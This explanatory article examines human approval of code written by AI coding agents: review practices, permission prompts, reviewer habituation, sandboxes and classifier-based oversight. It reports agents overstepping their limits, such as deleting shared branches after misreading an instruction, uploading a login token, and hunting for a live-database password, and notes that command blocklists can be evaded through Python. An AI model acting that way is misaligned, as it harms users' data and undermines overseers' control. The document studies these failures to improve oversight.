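# Human approval of AI-written code: accountability and real oversight

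## How a code change is approved, and what coding agents changed

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before the change joins the shared code. Many software companies and open-source projects, perhaps most, do it in some form. The reviewer reads the proposed lines, asks for corrections and then records an approval, also called a sign-off, which lets the change proceed.

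For decades, both the author and the reviewer of a code change were people. Now the author is often a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks in several steps, writing code and running commands itself. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) reports a survey from August and September 2026 on how often developers used such agents. Of the 241 who answered, just over half said about daily or more, and 12% said never. The survey measured how often developers used agents rather than how much of their code agents wrote, and the sample contained many heavy users, but AI laboratories also now rely on agents for much of their own code.

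Most organisations that let agents write software still require a person to approve the result. The process leading to approval determines whether that person checks the software or is mainly there to be held responsible if it fails.

### One change, from task to release

A hypothetical company processes card payments for shops. When a shop's connection drops mid-payment, the shop's system resends the request, and sometimes the customer pays twice. A developer on the payments team writes this up as a task and gives it to a coding agent. At this point, whoever sets the team's priorities can stop the change by turning the task down. Some firms have stricter approval requirements at this stage. Google Cloud requires a design document for every major change, and nobody may start building until every senior expert consulted, including security and reliability specialists, has approved it.

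The agent searches the existing code, edits nine files, writes tests, runs them and fixes what fails. Depending on its settings, it may pause to ask the developer for an action approval, which is permission for a single step such as running a command. The developer can stop the session or discard the result. Within the hour, the agent opens a 600-line pull request, a set of code changes proposed for review.

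*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a median of 24 changed lines across roughly nine million reviewed changes at Google between 2014 and 2016. It also cites earlier research on other companies, where the median was as high as 263 lines.

The 600 lines contain a fault. The new code treats two requests as the same one if the customer, shop and amount match and they arrive within ten minutes of each other. A customer who buys two identical coffees five minutes apart therefore pays for only one.

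Next, automated tests and analyses run, as they do on every proposed change. Programmers call these checks continuous integration (CI). A failure normally blocks the change, although Sadowski and colleagues describe checks at Google that a developer could override. In this example, every check passes because the agent wrote tests for the dropped connection but none for the second coffee.

Another engineer on the payments team then reviews the change. She sees the old and new lines side by side, along with a description and the test results. She can ask questions, demand changes or refuse, and she approves the change if she is satisfied.

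Approval means different things at different firms. Google describes three kinds in its published account of its review process. A peer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that other engineers can understand it, and marks it "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. A colleague with a special qualification in the programming language confirms that the code follows the language's conventions. In most reviews, one person gives all three approvals. When a change needs several approvals before release, they form a sign-off chain, but the invented company requires only the reviewer's approval.

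The developer then merges the pull request, which adds the change to the shared code. At this step, the author could merge a different version from the one the reviewer approved. Google Cloud allows only minimal edits after approval, and anything more substantial voids it. Google Cloud also reruns all the tests before the merge and rejects the change if any test fails.

The last step is release. A cautious firm sends the new version to a few servers first. At Google Cloud, an automated service compares the updated servers with unchanged ones and passes or fails the new version. The rollout typically takes a week, and a bad health signal pauses or reverses it. Engineers can also roll a release back later. But suppose the payments company monitors error rates and processor load. Its service reports success for the second coffee, so no alarm goes off, and a chain of cafés discovers the fault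 three weeks later, when it compares its till receipts with its bank statement. Review was the most likely place to catch the fault, but only if the reviewer had thought about how people buy coffee.

### What the second person was for

Firms required a second person to review code long before coding agents existed. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM formalised the code inspection, in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. This was slow, and most organisations have since moved to lighter reviews, which colleagues do in an online tool when it suits them.

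Human review was a modest filter for defects even when people wrote all the code. In a survey of 873 programmers at Microsoft, reported in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird found that 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. But of the 570 review comments they classified, only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% suggested improvements to readability and the like. At Google, only two of the 44 engineers whom Sadowski and colleagues surveyed about a recent change said that the comments had found a bug. A fair comparison with review today should use these results as its baseline.

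A second purpose of review is to share knowledge. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Review also meant that more than one person would know each piece of the code, so the knowledge was less likely to be lost when an employee left. Some programmers at Microsoft read reviews just to learn how a feature worked.

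Requiring a second person's approval also guards against fraud. Accountants have long separated duties so that the clerk who requests a payment cannot also release it. Similarly, an engineer who could write and release payments software alone could divert a few cents from every transaction. Google Cloud cites insider risk as its reason for allowing a change to its live systems only if someone other than the author has reviewed and explicitly approved it. Microsoft managers raised a milder concern, telling Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to change the code "secretly".

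Finally, review leaves an audit trail. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes records that let the company trace a running program to its source code, and then to how that code was submitted. After an incident, investigators can see what changed and who approved it.

These purposes require very different things of the reviewer. She has to read carefully to find the coffee fault, and the programmers in the Microsoft survey rated finding defects as the aim that requires the most understanding of a change. Knowledge spreads only if she learns something. The audit trail is complete as soon as she clicks "approve", even if she has read none of the code. Separation of duties falls in between. An honest colleague's presence deters some fraud, but she has to read the code to catch a theft disguised as routine code.

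When a person writes code, at least one human has usually thought it through before review, but when an agent writes it, the reviewer may be the first person to read it. The independence rule also weakens. If the agent counts as the author, the developer who gave it the task is "someone other than the author" and could approve the change without a second person involved. Banning agents from approving their own work would not prevent this.

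In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that mandatory human review should end because agents can find defects, enforce style and explain code more cheaply than colleagues can, while people approve machine-written code because it looks right and the tests pass. The paper relies on earlier studies and reports no new experiment, so its claim that agents already match human reviewers on every goal needs more support. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal accountability. The need for an accountable person would remain even if that person never found a fault.

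For *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson, about the future of code review. Several expected human review to survive automation, and one reason they gave was to protect the company from lawsuits.

### Oversight, accountability and liability

Oversight is a check by someone who has the time and understanding to find a fault and the power to stop the change. Accountability is the duty of an identified party to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Liability is accountability that is enforceable under a contract or the law, usually through payment or sanctions.

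The payments change can have any one of these without the rest, with a small qualification for liability.

If an engineer from another team comes across the pull request, spots the ten-minute rule and blocks the merge, as the company's settings allow, she is exercising oversight. But nobody asked her to look, so nobody would have asked her to explain if she had missed the fault.

Suppose instead that the assigned reviewer has six minutes to review the change before a meeting, and approves it. After the cafés complain, she has to explain her decision at an internal inquiry and loses her right to approve payments code. She is accountable, though she had no real chance of finding the fault in six minutes, and the cafés have no legal claim against her personally.

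The company's contract obliges it to cover the cafés' losses, even if no employee looked at the change and none ever has to answer for it. Liability is by definition a kind of accountability, so the company as a whole is accountable to the cafés. But the party that pays can be separate from the person who approved the change, and a company can be liable without any individual inside it being accountable.

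In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, developers who use agents and developers who don't overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes. Their agreement doesn't show whether developers are in a position to prevent those mistakes.

### What effective oversight requires

The most useful account of that position comes from outside software. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that the main purpose of overseeing an AI system is to reduce risk. It gives four conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a person to do so: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

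Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which for the payments reviewer means having authority. If she can click "request changes" but her manager merges anyway, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. A refusal that makes the team miss a deadline is still a real option, though an unattractive one. Removing the choice also seems to change how people see their own part. In a drone-crash experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

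Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. In code review, this requires understanding more than the changed lines. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which applies the idea to coding agents, oversight depends on how well developers understand the project. The paper warns that checks on an agent's behaviour and output may not reveal how a change fits the surrounding code. The payments reviewer also needs to know that cafés often sell the same thing twice in ten minutes, which no diff contains.

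Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure mainly as a threat to knowledge, not self-control. They say it can also threaten power in extreme cases, as when the chance to override a system lasts a split second. The six-minute reviewer lacks understanding because she lacks time, but a colleague with a free afternoon may still fail on self-control if worn out by the thirtieth pull request of the week.

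To have fitting intentions, the overseer must want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues point to role conflicts, such as that of a hiring manager who must both guard against unfair rankings and pick the strongest candidates. A reviewer whose own team has promised a large customer the double-charge fix by Friday faces a similar conflict.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and someone who also has fitting intentions provides effective oversight. They caution against reading this as a legal definition. On this account, a reviewer who could not have understood the change is not morally responsible for the cafés' losses, even though her name is on the approval.

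The conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) partly answers this by proposing ways to measure three of them. It measures competence by counting how many planted faults a reviewer catches unaided, time by comparing the median review time with the time allowed, and authority by running drills that record how long a halt takes. Motive is harder to measure, and the nearest indicators are reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest. The payments company could run the competence test now by planting something like the ten-minute rule in a pull request and seeing whether anyone objects.

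## Approving an agent's actions while it works

Before anyone reviews the payments pull request, the developer who set the task may have approved dozens of the agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the default settings of six agents. Three asked before editing files in the project they were working on, and the other three edited them without asking.

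When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks a developer to approve a file edit, it shows the proposed change in full. For commands, however, most products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang et al., 2026). An approved command runs with the developer's own access rights, so it can usually open or delete anything the developer can.

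She may also be able to approve future commands without seeing them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. About half of command-line users had written their own rule allowing some commands. Many of these rules let any Python program run, which effectively permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

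### Effects outside the pull request

A pull request shows only changes to the files that a team tracks, so a code reviewer cannot tell from it which files an agent read. Suppose the payments agent fails to log in to a test system, searches the developer's machine for another password and finds the one for the live database. The nine files it edited would look the same if it had never searched. The pull request also would not show that the agent had deleted a file if that file was outside the project or had not yet been saved to the team's version history.

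Anthropic has seen similar behaviour in agents used by its own staff. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, and 42% of those involved harm outside the project. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. People choose which incidents to publish, so these figures are poor evidence of how often agents cause harm, but the reports do show how an ordinary request can go wrong. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead,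 because the command line treats that symbol as shorthand for the directory.

Reading the command carefully may not be enough either. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine command to build a program that relies on a malicious outside package. During the build, the package reads the developer's private login key and changes her command-line settings. The approval prompt shows only the familiar build command, so although she can refuse it, she doesn't know she has a reason to.

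### How closely developers look

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers about their code reviews and their approvals of agents' actions. They recruited people in August and September 2026, first through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions, removing 122 for problems such as duplicate or incomplete answers, 251 because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast, and seven after reading them individually. The sample was not random, and almost two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States. The results rely on developers' own accounts of what they do.

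Just over half of the developers (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The 61% figure may overstate the problem. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and the figure includes developers who often approved just one type with little or no checking, which can be sensible for a familiar, low-risk command. Across the whole sample, the share of developers who often did this ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The 21% is more worrying, because an exposed secret can do serious damage and is hard to dismiss as routine.

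Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check their requests less closely. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy that developers allowed in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved each of the seven types of action without close review. The two were positively correlated in 48 of the 77 combinations, although the correlations were weak to moderate. The researchers found no sign that these developers compensated with other safeguards.

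Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. A gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show why. Developers who approve loosely may run into more incidents, or those who follow the subject closely may also trust themselves to spot trouble later.

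Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked more directly about reading the prompts, first in interviews with 18 practitioners and then in a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, nearly half said they read the requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

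### Why attention fades

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode. Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August 2026. A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive, because most requests are harmless and an attentive person would approve nearly all of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they evidently do object to some requests, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

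A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. During each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

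Anthropic published this result in support of a product that replaces human approval. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes stayed the same throughout. The testers who reached 50 prompts may already have been faster clickers, but the decline also fits what psychologists know about repeated warnings.

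Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements as they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Their attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less and less.

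Vance and colleagues use a theory that the brain compares each new warning with a stored model of earlier ones and responds less if they match. Warnings that kept changing their appearance held people's attention better. *The Fog of Warnings* adds that habituation can spread from routine notifications to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell the two apart.

Permission prompts create close to ideal conditions for habituation. The same box appears repeatedly with a similar line of code, and the right answer is nearly always yes. Because habituation is largely unconscious, telling developers to pay more attention will probably do little to prevent it.

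### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

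Watching an agent's changes while ignoring its approval prompts can be a reasonable way to supervise it. A developer who does this may learn more about where the work is heading than one who reads 40 similar commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

However, interruptions could rise even if nobody were watching more closely. A developer who approves each step can object at the prompt, but one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent. Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong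 direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Watching therefore works best for mistakes that develop slowly and that the developer can undo. If the payments agent starts rewriting the wrong part of the checkout, she can stop it ten minutes later and easily undo its changes. But if it sends a password to an outside server, the password has leaked before she can react.

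### Fewer requests for a person to judge

Restricting the agent's access can reduce the number of prompts. A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits the files and network connections available to a command. If the password for the live database is outside the sandbox, the payments agent cannot read it. But real work often needs something from outside. Zhong and colleagues describe sandboxes that blocked tests and builds, after which the tool offered to run the command again without protection. Repeated offers led some users to turn the sandbox off. Even a working sandbox does not stop an agent from deleting the files inside it.

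Lists of forbidden commands are easier to get around. A rule against the usual delete command does not stop an agent from deleting a file with Python.

Users can also set rules in advance for whole categories of action, but this may only postpone the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared such rules with step-by-step approval and automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and those who wrote rules set most of them to "ask". Their rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted.

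Making an agent's actions reversible reduces the need to get each approval decision right. Version control already does this for edits to tracked code. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, an experimental file system that extends the idea to other files by holding back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agents noticed and undid the damage, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions and matched the usual success rate. Because nobody can undo a leak, YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

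Anthropic has gone further and replaced most prompts with an automatic classifier, a separate AI model that decides which actions may proceed. This "auto mode" became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. As Anthropic described the design, the classifier does not check file reads and edits inside the project, or actions the user has specifically allowed. It judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to allow an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

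In an early test on 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic staff were using, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions that overstepped the agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared version history.

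In the later experiment with paid testers, only 13.6% of the people refused the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. That is strong evidence against relying on tired people to read prompts, but it does not show that the classifier is better than a careful expert. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

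The classifier also takes some control away from the developer. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over. The developer may still be held responsible for actions the classifier allows, depending partly on the vendor's terms.

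Whichever method a team uses, a log of the agent's actions would let someone check afterwards what it did. Wu and colleagues recommend reviewing these logs alongside the code, but only 20% of the developers they surveyed logged or audited agent actions. Without a log, the payments reviewer would see nine edited files and passing tests, but not that the agent had also opened the password file.

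## How much time reviewers have

A log of the agent's actions would give the payments reviewer more information, but she would need time to read it. She already has only six minutes to review 600 lines of code, or 100 lines a minute.

Reviewing code takes time from a programmer's other work. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) cites a 2013 survey in which people working on open-source software spent an average of 6.4 hours a week on reviews. The time available for each change depends on how many changes arrive and how many colleagues share the reviewing.

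### Silent approvals before agents

Reviewers leave little record of how long they spend reading, so researchers often count comments instead. A substantive review is a human review with at least one comment written by the reviewer, and a silent approval is a human approval with no written comment.

Reviewers often approved code without comment before agents wrote much of it. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) found that 64.7% of the pull requests it examined from five large software projects had comment-free reviews. ("LGTM" stands for "looks good to me", and a "smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of trouble.) When the researchers read reviews by hand, they found that superficial reviews were 3.5 times as common among those without comments as among those with them.

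A lack of comments is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that nobody read the code. A reviewer may read a clean 20-line fix carefully and have nothing to say. Comments don't prove careful review either, since a reviewer may object to a variable's name without having followed the logic.

The pull requests with comment-free reviews also had more late commits, which are changes the author adds after approval. The reviewer may never see these changes, a problem that Google Cloud's limit on later edits addresses. But the study found no significant difference in how often developers reopened the associated issues, so it gives little reason to think that approvals without comments let more faults through. Reopened issues are a coarse measure, though, because a fault can also be reported as a new issue.

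In some large projects, nearly two-thirds of pull requests received no comments, and any claim that agents have made review less thorough has to use that as its baseline.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed its engineers, telling them to double their productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company would measure productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

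It reached the target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the email went out. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI tools and kept rising with heavier use. He and colleagues estimated this by comparing the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output per developer by about 1.5 times at the level of use in April 2026. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

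Whatever the cause, the number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the amount of code to read rose faster than the number of pull requests. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

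The company's review process changed as follows. Most of the figures are approximate.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive human review | 39% | 21% |
| A silent approval | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Nearly a third of the changes ended up with no human review. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, without a human check. The share of human reviews with a comment fell from roughly 44% to 31%.

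But the median reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The company also had more reviewers, so the total number of substantive reviews must have grown, by roughly two-thirds if the table's shares are applied to the total volume. That was not nearly enough to keep up with the growth in code.

A person can do more than three commented reviews a month. Some reviewers at the company did far more, which is why He and colleagues preferred the median to the mean. The figure may have stayed flat because people were willing or allowed to spend only so much time on review, given a target that rewarded them for merging their own work.

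### What the merge and revert rates leave out

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. They note that this rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become more lenient.

Reverts are more informative because they undo changes that have already been merged. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times the earlier level, but pull requests of all kinds rose to 1.8 times, so reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests.

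The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within seven days, developers with an AI-written change were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than developers with another change. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. The 0.5-point gap could easily be due to chance, which suggests that these developers were busier in general rather than especially busy fixing things.

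He and colleagues caution that the company may have applied its AI label to safer changes, that a growing volume of pull requests can dilute the share that are reverts, and that neither reverts nor quick fixes capture every defect, service failure or maintenance problem. Both measures could miss the payments fault, for example. The cafés noticed it three weeks after release, outside even the study's longer 14-day window, and a different engineer might eventually repair it without a revert.

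He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They also received about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with the AI-labeled changes. That may be right, but the 20% measures elapsed time, which includes hours when the reviewer was doing something else.

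In the same comparison, AI-written changes were about as likely as other changes to get a human review. Review coverage therefore seems to have fallen for both, which fits a shortage of reviewing time better than a special trust in AI.

It is unclear how far this generalises. The company set no spending limits on AI tools, had many new repositories and pushed hard for adoption, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for a typical firm.

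### Open-source AI projects

Open-source projects review code in public, so outsiders can count the reviews across many organisations. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted them at 224 organisations with AI projects for *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which proposes that auditors test whether developers understand their own work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

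By the end, 17% of pull requests contained signs of AI use. The true share must be higher, because AI use on a developer's own machine often leaves no trace in the pull request. Among regular contributors, the median increase in code submitted was 183%.

Around 80% of pull requests without detected AI use had a formal review by a person other than the author, both in early 2024 and in the later period. For pull requests with detected AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

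This gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor. In a simple count, somebody who opens 200 pull requests has 200 times the influence of somebody who opens one. A few prolific AI users whose changes got little review could produce the whole gap, even if reviewers generally treated AI-written code like any other. The weighted result better reflects how a typical contributor's work fares. The simple count still matters for safety, because the unreviewed code goes into the software whoever submitted it.

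Accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, which Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, received the least review. Bodkin and colleagues classified these accounts by volume alone, whether or not they showed signs of using AI, and counted 42 that had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters. People reviewed about half of such accounts' pull requests in early 2024, but the rate later fell below 30%. Among repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell only to around 40%, so changes in the mix of projects explain some of the drop.

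They also found that, among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines fell. By June 2026 it was at 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use and 46% for the rest.

Bodkin and colleagues say this suggests reduced attention, and per line of code it probably does. But a contributor who submits 2.8 times as much code and draws comments at 46% of the old rate still gets about 30% more comments in total. AI-written code may also be wordier, which would lower the rate even if reviewers raised all the same points. Reviewers may be giving as much attention as before, or slightly more, but spreading it over far more code, as at the company that He and colleagues studied.

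That would also help explain why comments fell on pull requests without detected AI use. A maintainer who has twice as much to read has less time for each change, including those written by hand. Some of the pull requests without detected AI use probably also contained AI-written code.

### When changes arrive faster than anyone can check them

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) presents a simple model of where this leads. Changes that need approval arrive at a rate G, and reviewers can meaningfully verify them at a rate H. Verifying a change requires understanding what it does and what could go wrong, not just seeing that the tests passed. A firm can raise G almost indefinitely by running more agents in parallel, but H depends on human time and attention, so it grows at most in proportion to the number of reviewers.

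As long as G is no greater than H, reviewers can understand everything they approve. As G rises above H, they have less time for each change and their checks get worse. Romanchuk and Bondar propose a threshold, τ. Once G exceeds τ × H, a reviewer has too little time to work out what each change does, and her approval no longer depends on understanding it. They describe this as a sudden switch and call what follows "ritual review".

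Suppose the payments reviewer can verify six changes a day and τ is 1.5. With six changes, she understands each one. With eight, she checks less thoroughly but still bases her decision on the code. With more than nine, according to the model, she approves any change that has passed its tests.

The result is what Romanchuk and Bondar call a responsibility vacuum, a term that earlier research on AI in healthcare had also used. It is a decision that was made although nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. For a decision D and any person or body E, they write:

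ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

Authority here means the formal right to make the decision. Capacity means having the time and ability to understand how the change works and how it might fail, well enough to justify taking responsibility for it.

The definition helps explain why agents matter even if reviewers were never very thorough. A developer who writes a change and has the right to merge it normally has both authority and capacity, so there is no vacuum even if her reviewer approves the change without opening it. If an agent writes the change and the developer and the reviewer both skim it, nobody who approved or merged it understood it.

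Other parts of the model are weaker. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data, and the code in their paper is only illustrative. They say their argument requires only that some threshold exists, whatever its value. It is hard to dispute that one exists, since nobody could understand 10,000 changes a day. But without a value for τ, a manager whose reviewers each get 20 changes a week cannot use the model to tell whether that is too many.

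The sudden switch is also doubtful, because it depends on a reviewer dividing her time roughly evenly, so that every review becomes too short at once. She could instead read the six changes that worry her most and approve the rest unread. The median reviewer in the study by He and colleagues seems to have done something similar, commenting in about as many reviews as before while approving many more without comment. The share of substantive reviews in that study declined gradually, with no obvious collapse, although company-wide figures could hide sharper changes in individual reviewers.

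With this kind of selection, a firm can still have a responsibility vacuum for some decisions but not others, because nobody may have understood the changes she approved without close review. It therefore matters a great deal whether she picks the right six. The ten-minute rule looks like ordinary housekeeping, so she might well have passed over it.

The standard for capacity is high enough that many approvals may have failed it even before coding agents were in use. Romanchuk and Bondar say that the model works as intended at low volumes, but they don't show that reviewers with enough time used that time to understand the code.

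### Letting the queue grow

A responsibility vacuum can occur only if somebody lets a change through. If reviewers cannot keep up, a firm could leave the remaining changes waiting. G would then exceed H, but approvals would be no less careful.

Romanchuk and Bondar exclude this by assuming in their model that the organisation favours throughput over depth of verification. They also assume that agents can outpace any fixed number of reviewers, that a person must formally approve changes, that responsibility attaches to each decision separately, and that nobody owns a whole batch of decisions. They acknowledge that a firm could limit how many changes its agents produce, but it would then lose much of the speed that automation offers.

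If a team receives 40 changes a week and can properly review only 30, its backlog grows by ten a week. After 13 weeks, 130 changes are waiting, more than four weeks of reviewing. By then, many of them no longer fit the surrounding code, so someone has to revise them before merging.

Developers were impatient with much shorter delays before agents became common. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) describes their frustration at waiting hours or days for approval of changes as small as a one- or two-line formatting fix. It also discusses commit-then-review, in which a change joins the shared code before a colleague reads it. This removes the delay, but the reviewer can no longer stop the change in advance, so it suits a formatting fix much better than a change to how shops charge their customers.

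The company that He and colleagues studied let its queue grow for a while. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge, among merged pull requests, rose to a peak of about 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a substantive human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall time fell because the company sent a smaller share of changes through careful review, which was still slower than before the surge.

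The arrival rate did not force the company to do this. It could have run fewer agents or accepted longer delays, but either would have made it harder to keep its promise to double the number of merged pull requests. This kind of responsibility vacuum comes from a management decision about what to do with the excess, even if nobody recognises it as a decision at the time.

He and colleagues recommend making that decision openly. They suggest that firms set targets for how much code is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside their targets for output, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and keep a record of the code that people no longer read. Keeping this record takes little effort, and the payments company could at least use it to see where an undetected ten-minute rule is most likely to be.

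### A million lines in eleven days

Sometimes no realistic number of reviewers could read the code in time. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days in May 2026. At its peak, Claude was writing about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner's account is not neutral, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and he used an unreleased version of one of its models for much of the work.

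A reviewer who reads 500 lines an hour would need about 1,071 hours to read 535,496 lines, or nearly 27 working weeks of 40 hours. That speed is an assumption, and Sumner gives no figure for how fast people read code. At 200 lines an hour, it would take about 2,677 hours, and at 1,000, about 535.

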